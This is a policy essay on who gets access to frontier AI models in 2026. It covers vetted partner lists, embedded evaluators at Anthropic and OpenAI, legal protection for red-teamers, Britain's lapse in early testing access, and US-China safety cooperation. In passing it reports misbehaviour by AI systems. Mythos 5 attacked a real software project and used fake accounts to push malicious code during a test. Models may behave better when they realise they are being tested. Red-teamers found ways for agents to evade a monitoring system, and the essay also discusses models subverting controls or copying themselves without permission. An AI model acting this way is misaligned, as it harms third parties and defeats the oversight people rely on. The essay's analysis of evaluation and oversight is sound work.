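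In July the government's role appeared to grow. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that officials now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The approvals reportedly ran through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

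The June executive order did not explain how developers and the government would choose trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the whitelist as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Anyone who doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether to apply or how to improve a failed application. Large companies can pay someone in Washington to find out, which few university departments can do.

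### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In June, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, made the most developed criticism of this system. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects that a few people are deciding who may use it, on terms that outsiders can't see. She expects three consequences.

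Access terms are fragmented because each company sets its own tiers. Some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have been given or how much freedom they have to test a model. Evaluators also have no agreed standard for access. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

The June order showed that allies could lose access to a model overnight. Hurel thinks this will push other countries to build their own models or rely on Chinese open-weight ones.

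She considers capture the most serious danger. Each company negotiates with Washington alone, so officials can pressure them one at a time. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. It may not want to refuse either, because early government access can help it win contracts. A published standard would give companies something to cite when officials ask for more.

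The best defense of vetting is that it lets some people use models that would otherwise be closed to everyone. Hurel herself lists reasons for tiered access, such as giving vetted experts a version without guardrails. In June, vetted defenders got Mythos 5 back before anyone got Fable 5. Without a way to tell users apart, officials would probably have kept both models offline. There had been no middle option for the bird-flu papers because no vetting system existed.

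The strength of this reply depends on what the company would have done without vetting. It is strong for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never planned to sell to the public. OpenAI, however, considered Sol safe enough to release widely within weeks, so the reply is weak in that case. Sol's approved list took access away from more people than it helped, even if the delay gave defenders a useful head start.

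The criteria for vetting also don't need to be secret. Hurel proposes publishing what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to show, and limiting access to a set period and a specific task. Officials could publish these criteria without revealing anything about how a model attacks software. But when Hurel discusses who needs access, she covers governments, evaluators and cyber defenders in detail and mentions other researchers only in passing. A standard built around those three groups could leave academics with no more access than they have now.

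### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies can let outsiders study sensitive information without publishing it by hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but remain employed by another organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore study the information and publish their conclusions.

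In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and roughly the same tools as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists what the company withholds, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It also requires METR to wall them off from METR's other employees, because METR works with Anthropic's competitors.

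Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, the company decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, with the deepest access and similar publication rights. Anthropic can still make METR remove information in categories fixed in advance, and has the final say on what falls into them.

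OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations taking part. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have published more detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

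| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Task | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert controls on them | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good |
| What the company can redact | Categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
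| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Right to describe the limits | Can say what access it had | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can say which requests OpenAI refused |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense for a weakness that OpenAI has not yet fixed, but it makes less sense for a finding about how a model behaves in training, which gives an attacker little to use.

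Critics noted that these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce says it isn't getting that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That is unlikely to reassure an employee with a safety complaint. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

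The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably a bigger problem. The main reason to embed evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can appear before release, and Transluce can't describe that behaviour in public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but other researchers can't learn from the findings.

### What has inside access produced?

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show some of what outside researchers can learn from such access. On October 20, METR published a review of the company's August report on misalignment risk. It had agreed to do the review under older, stricter terms. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. The private version of the report included past cases of worrying behaviour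 and how the monitors had responded. After reading them, METR judged the monitoring weaker, and some risks of sabotage in safety research higher, than the public version suggested. Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it didn't ask for any redactions.

METR next assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

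Readers therefore know that METR disagreed with Anthropic, but can't fully check who was right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned of this problem in September. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for outsiders to "verify" much, and that nobody can develop good safety standards from opaque judgements. An auditor can certify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. To do that, they need other scientists to see the evidence and argue about it.

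The security framing seems to have both helped and hurt here. Anthropic and OpenAI both connect their programmes to the White House accord of September, so political pressure over dangerous models probably got evaluators their access. But much of what the evaluators then couldn't publish was commercial information, which looser security rules would not have released.

The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but would prefer that the money come from governments or a pooled fund. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, but a security agency that provided it might also require clearances and impose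 nationality rules.

### Can a tester get into legal trouble?

Researchers without an agreement have to consider that a company or prosecutor may object to their tests. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

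The second promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, matters more than it may seem. Suing a researcher is slow and embarrassing for a company, but an automatic system can suspend an account in seconds, often because the researcher's prompts look just like an attacker's.

Companies have only partly adopted protections for good-faith AI research. HackerOne published standard terms in January 2026 that any company can adopt, but some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reporting programmes still require confidentiality. The protections are voluntary promises by individual companies and don't bind prosecutors.

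The main American hacking law punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. Jailbreaking a model through one's own account probably doesn't count, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break this law merely by misusing access they already have. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers gives further protection, but it defines their work as looking for security flaws. Someone who tests a model for deception or bias may not qualify, so in this case calling the work "security" would help a safety researcher.

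US copyright law also favours security research. It prohibits people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but exempts good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for a similar exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it that October, largely because it thought the obstacle was companies' terms of use and account bans rather than copyright law. That reasoning supports the case for a technical safe harbour. The office reviews these exemptions every three years, so researchers can try again in 2027.

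The executive order of June 2026 made hacking with AI a priority for prosecutors. It created no new crime, and an academic who attacks a model on her own computer has little reason to worry. The legal risk is greater for people who study agents, because an agent may attack someone its tester never meant to involve, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's July test. The hacking law generally requires intent, which a careful tester would lack. But a government institute can explain such an accident to prosecutors far more easily than a doctoral student can, and a university's lawyers may decide that the experiment isn't worth the legal risk.

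### Measuring the effect

The benefits of access are easier to document than the research that a lack of access prevented. For a trial review of its chemical and biological risk report, Anthropic gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 further questions in two months. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that when they started testing, the system didn't cover reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

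These projects involved very few people. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have twelve members between them.

No comparable evidence shows what everyone else lost. Even if Anthropic published how often Fable's newer classifier blocks harmless requests, that figure would not show how often it blocks safety experiments. Biologists had better evidence about their own rules because someone surveyed them and counted their papers. AI companies could provide some of this evidence by reporting how many researchers apply for each tier, how many they reject and how long the others wait, but someone would still have to survey the people who never applied.

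## Can allies and rivals still cooperate on AI safety?

Foreign governments, like academics, need a company's permission to study its unreleased models. In September 2026 Britain found that it also needed permission from the White House. Cooperation with China may still be possible, even if the United States hesitates to let a close ally test American models. Some safety research doesn't require anyone to hand over a model, and rivals have worked together even on nuclear weapons.

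### How Britain lost early access

On September 1 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. The company had never bypassed the institute before, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic said that only some American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to add others, including foreign partners. UK AISI did test Astra, which OpenAI released two days later and rates as having a "critical" level of hacking ability.

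A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names three affected models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on September 22.

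American officials said they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that these were "American companies" and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model.

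The worry about American systems is reasonable for Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards and few users. Anyone who gets such a model early could find flaws in American software before American defenders do. The worry is less convincing for models the companies were launching anyway, although testers often get versions with fewer safeguards than customers do. The claim about a general policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

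The White House seems to have relied on a request rather than a legal order. A request was enough because the companies had only ever given Britain access voluntarily. Anthropic appears to have complied. It may have felt more pressure than OpenAI because the government could still reimpose the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the episode raised fears in Britain of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a related fear that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

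The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Neither article mentions a guarantee against another such request.

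### What does a second tester add?

UK AISI had recently shown its value. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in the institute's July test, both the institute and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they might have realised they were being tested. If Anthropic had studied the incident alone, the public would have heard only one interpretation.

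Two teams can also estimate how much both have missed. Suppose, as an illustration, that American testers find 12 serious flaws in a model. British testers, working separately, find 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The British team found half of the flaws on the American list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at about:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, but a single team can't make this estimate. The teams have to work separately on the same version of the model and compare their lists afterwards.

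The delay's effect on safety is harder to judge. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, and up to four models came out without the usual British tests. Nobody has publicly identified a flaw that the institute would have caught. Mythos 5.1 had other outside testers, and the institute could still examine publicly available models after their release, though too late to influence the launch. But the delay came at a bad time, because Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment on the day it launched Mythos 5.1.

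American officials could get early access to a model without shutting out the British if both governments tested it at the same time. Their institutes did this in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Giving a second government access slightly increases the risk of a leak, but the companies' own security may be a bigger weakness. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, as saying that AI companies' security would not prevent "an adversarial country from stealing the models".

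### A network with a new name

Allies also test models together through a network of government institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In a pilot exercise, they used testing software from Britain and Singapore. Such exercises help because two countries can get different scores on what they think is the same test, for example if one gives the model more time or better tools.

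In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the American institute had done six months earlier, and emphasizes measuring what AI systems can do. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. It also narrows the network's stated purpose, since a government can't decide how much risk to accept from good measurements alone.

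Better measurement would help every member, but the network can't make a company hand over a model. Most of the strongest closed models are American, so the other members are at least as exposed to a White House request as Britain was. Kenya's lobbying would be unlikely to work as well as Narayan's.

### What could rivals safely work on?

Cooperation with a rival carries risks that hardly arise between allies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four:

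1. **Stronger AI everywhere.** Some safety techniques also make models more capable. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes them both better behaved and more useful.
2. **A stronger rival.** The other side may gain more from the joint work, or from the computers and knowledge it gets access to along the way.
3. **Exposed secrets.** A team that wants to know how badly AI could damage a country's digital infrastructure has to know where that infrastructure is weak.
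4. **Sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main worry with a rival | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Fix in advance what inspectors can measure, and develop the tools in the open |
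| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to suit their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems, or tampers with it | Add safeguards against misuse, or share only testing software |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Testers reveal national secrets, or techniques for getting the most out of a model | Choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

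Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared protocols the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise against trying the other two. Verification is easier because it only has to confirm a claim. Inspectors who try to find out what data a model learned from may discover something valuable, but they discover much less if they only check whether it learned from a dataset that both sides already have. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory to watch military activity, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

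Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record existing knowledge. For example, Chinese and American officials could agree on what counts as an AI incident and whom to notify, without either side showing the other a model. They could also agree on how to protect model weights from theft, as countries already do for cryptographic equipment, while keeping their security arrangements private.

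This ranking covers only risks, and Bucknall and colleagues leave benefits to later work, so the safest projects may not be the most useful. Agreeing on a definition of an incident, for example, doesn't find any flaws. Verification could be extremely useful, because neither government is likely to accept limits on AI that it can't check, but the tools aren't ready. Methods for mathematically proving that software meets a specification don't yet work for language models, and hardware that could reliably report how a data centre is being used was still at an early stage in 2025.

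Misalignment evaluations may also be easier to share than the ranking suggests, because they seldom require dangerous knowledge. But some of the most worrying misalignment of 2026 showed up in hacking tests, which are among the hardest to share with a rival.

Some of this exchange happens without any agreement. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best open models, so UK AISI could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 without asking Moonshot for help. Western safety researchers therefore get a fairly good view of Chinese AI. Chinese researchers can't examine Mythos in the same way, so they have to take much of what American companies say on trust.

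### Who is talking to whom?

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last full year of data. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

Governments did much less together. American and Chinese leaders first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was more about nuclear weapons than AI, and it didn't require either country to change how it develops models.

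Unofficial talks went further into the technical questions. Western and Chinese scientists meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and at a meeting in Venice they proposed joint research on verification. Both countries also took part in the interim version of the International AI Safety Report in 2024. Chinese developers have signed their own voluntary safety commitments, which can at least be compared with the promises of Western companies. Such contacts can survive a diplomatic dispute, much as incident responders kept working together after the UN cyber talks collapsed in 2017. But scientists can't promise that their governments will let inspectors into a data centre.

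Governments' next chance to cooperate may come through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Butcher reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. Trump prefers to let American developers largely regulate themselves, so Burnham may find the United States as hard to persuade as China.

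### A threat to the nation or to humanity?

Some influential writers think the United States should concentrate on staying ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far more capable than people could arrive within a few years and that America had to build it first. His argument is partly about safety. He thinks a lead of a year or two, unlike one of only a month or two, would give the United States time to spend an extra six months on alignment research at the most dangerous stage. He therefore worries a great deal about Chinese spies stealing a model.

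*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also starts from competition between states but reaches a different conclusion. It proposes something like nuclear deterrence, in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to build a destabilising AI system. The United States would face the same threat, so the plan is meant to restrain every country rather than help one win.

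Critics of this approach draw on a 2023 study by the political scientist Nathan Sears of how governments responded to ten dangers, from the atomic bomb to biodiversity loss. In each case, some people had presented the danger as a threat to humanity that required joint action, a move scholars call macrosecuritization. Sears found that these attempts usually failed when the great powers thought mainly about their own survival. After the Second World War, for example, governments discussed putting atomic energy under international control, but the United States and the Soviet Union came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb.

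This history also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb program had failed, and in the late 1950s many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" that didn't exist, so a government that thinks it is in a race may not realize it is ahead. Aschenbrenner also expects advanced AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they would have a reason to attack before the United States finished building such a system.

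Sears's evidence comes from only ten cases, and he defines failed framing partly by whether it reduced the danger enough, so its link to poor results is less surprising. Rivalry between great powers might also cause both the nationalist language and the lack of cooperation. In that case, speaking of humanity instead of the nation wouldn't change much. The successes he counts include the protection of the ozone layer, but countries gave up little military power when they replaced the chemicals that damaged it. They may have to give up much more to restrain AI.

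### When enemies feared the same weapon

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons while treating them as a matter of national security. In the early 1960s American officials shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had these devices too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

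The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They did so largely out of self-interest, since every new nuclear power would have made each of them less secure. Sears counts non-proliferation among the partial successes of the appeal to humanity, but national interest was just as good a reason for it.

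A treaty on nuclear testing shows how verification research can help rivals cooperate. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to catch a violation. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990.

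The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a warning that a government can accept the language of shared danger and still cheat. The convention banned biological weapons on behalf of all mankind but provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, went on to build an enormous secret programme.

Rivals seem to have cooperated best when both feared a particular event, such as an accidental nuclear launch, and could help prevent it without giving away an advantage. Some AI risks fit this pattern. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to use a model to make a biological weapon, or a model to escape its developer's control. If American researchers found a reliable way to stop models from copying themselves without permission, the United States would probably benefit from telling China. The same reasoning doesn't apply to hacking ability, because both governments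 want it.

The critics are therefore right that focusing on national survival makes broad restraint difficult, but it doesn't rule out narrower agreements. Aschenbrenner's supporters have to explain why China would sign even a narrow agreement if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Is securitization a choice?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objects to a premise that Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* share, that security agencies will inevitably take over advanced AI. When he wrote in spring 2025, the Pentagon was spending little on AI by its own standards, and private investors were paying for most of the progress. He points out that phones and the internet became strategically vital without becoming military projects.

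He suspects that some of the people predicting a takeover stand to gain from it. Large AI companies could use close ties with government to keep out competitors, defence contractors could win more work, and safety advocates could find a message that appeals to Republicans. Once enough people believe the prediction, others start adjusting their plans and language to it (he jokes about everyone hurrying to rename the safety institute), which helps make it come true.

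He warns that the costs include less democratic oversight, because officials can tell outside experts that they don't know the secret facts, and more conflict over who gets access to the best models. He also thinks an open military race would lead developers to cut corners on safety.

Part of this argument is now out of date, because the security apparatus became much more involved in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Leicht had allowed that an outside shock could have this effect, and he considered support for securitization reasonable as long as people argued for it instead of treating it as inevitable. His claim that the process is irreversible looks too strong so far, since the government reversed both the June export order and its decision on British testing within weeks. Bureaucratic routines are a better example of what he feared, since nobody has set an end date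 for the NSA's role in deciding which models count as dangerous.

The British episode supports his main point. Officials decided to withhold the models, then reversed that decision after an ally objected, although the models were no less capable in October than in September.

### What suspicion does to scientists

Scientific ties may be harder to restore than access to a model. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, a 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports about 160 indictments, few of which led to charges or convictions related to national security. Since 2018 American and Chinese researchers have published fewer papers together in a range of fields. Joint papers between Americans and Europeans also declined, which the essay takes as evidence that suspicion of China discouraged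 international work in general. Covid is another possible cause, since it disrupted travel and laboratories everywhere.

The National Institutes of Health's investigations into scientists' foreign ties, which began the same year, provide a better test. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia et al., 2024) used publication records from 2010 to 2021 for more than 113,000 American scientists to compare those who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the investigations began, scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure of productivity accounted for papers' impact. The pandemic is a less likely explanation here because both groups lived through it, although China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

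Fear also spread to far more people than were prosecuted. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 45% of those who had received federal grants said they now avoided applying for them. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures, but even half those percentages would be a large effect from about 160 indictments.

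These findings apply only partly to AI safety. Biomedical scientists depend heavily on federal grants, which gives the government an easy way to investigate them. Many AI safety researchers work for companies or charities, so a threat to federal grants would affect them less. The direct loss of joint papers might also be small, because most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

But AI safety is more vulnerable in another way, because frontier research takes place in a few companies that employ many foreigners, and the June order showed that the government can bar all of them from a model at once. A Chinese researcher choosing between a laboratory in California and one in Beijing must consider that she might lose access to her own project. If she goes home, the United States loses her work on safety and China gains someone who knows how American models are built, which is a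 poor result even for an official who cares only about staying ahead.

The US government could reduce this fear fairly easily by saying which subjects researchers may discuss with Chinese colleagues without a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's exemption for disclosing software flaws is a precedent, and a similar exemption for AI could start with incident reports and verification methods. In August 2024 the US let its 45-year-old science agreement with China lapse. The two governments signed a narrower version that December, but it leaves out critical technologies such as AI, so it gives safety researchers little reassurance.
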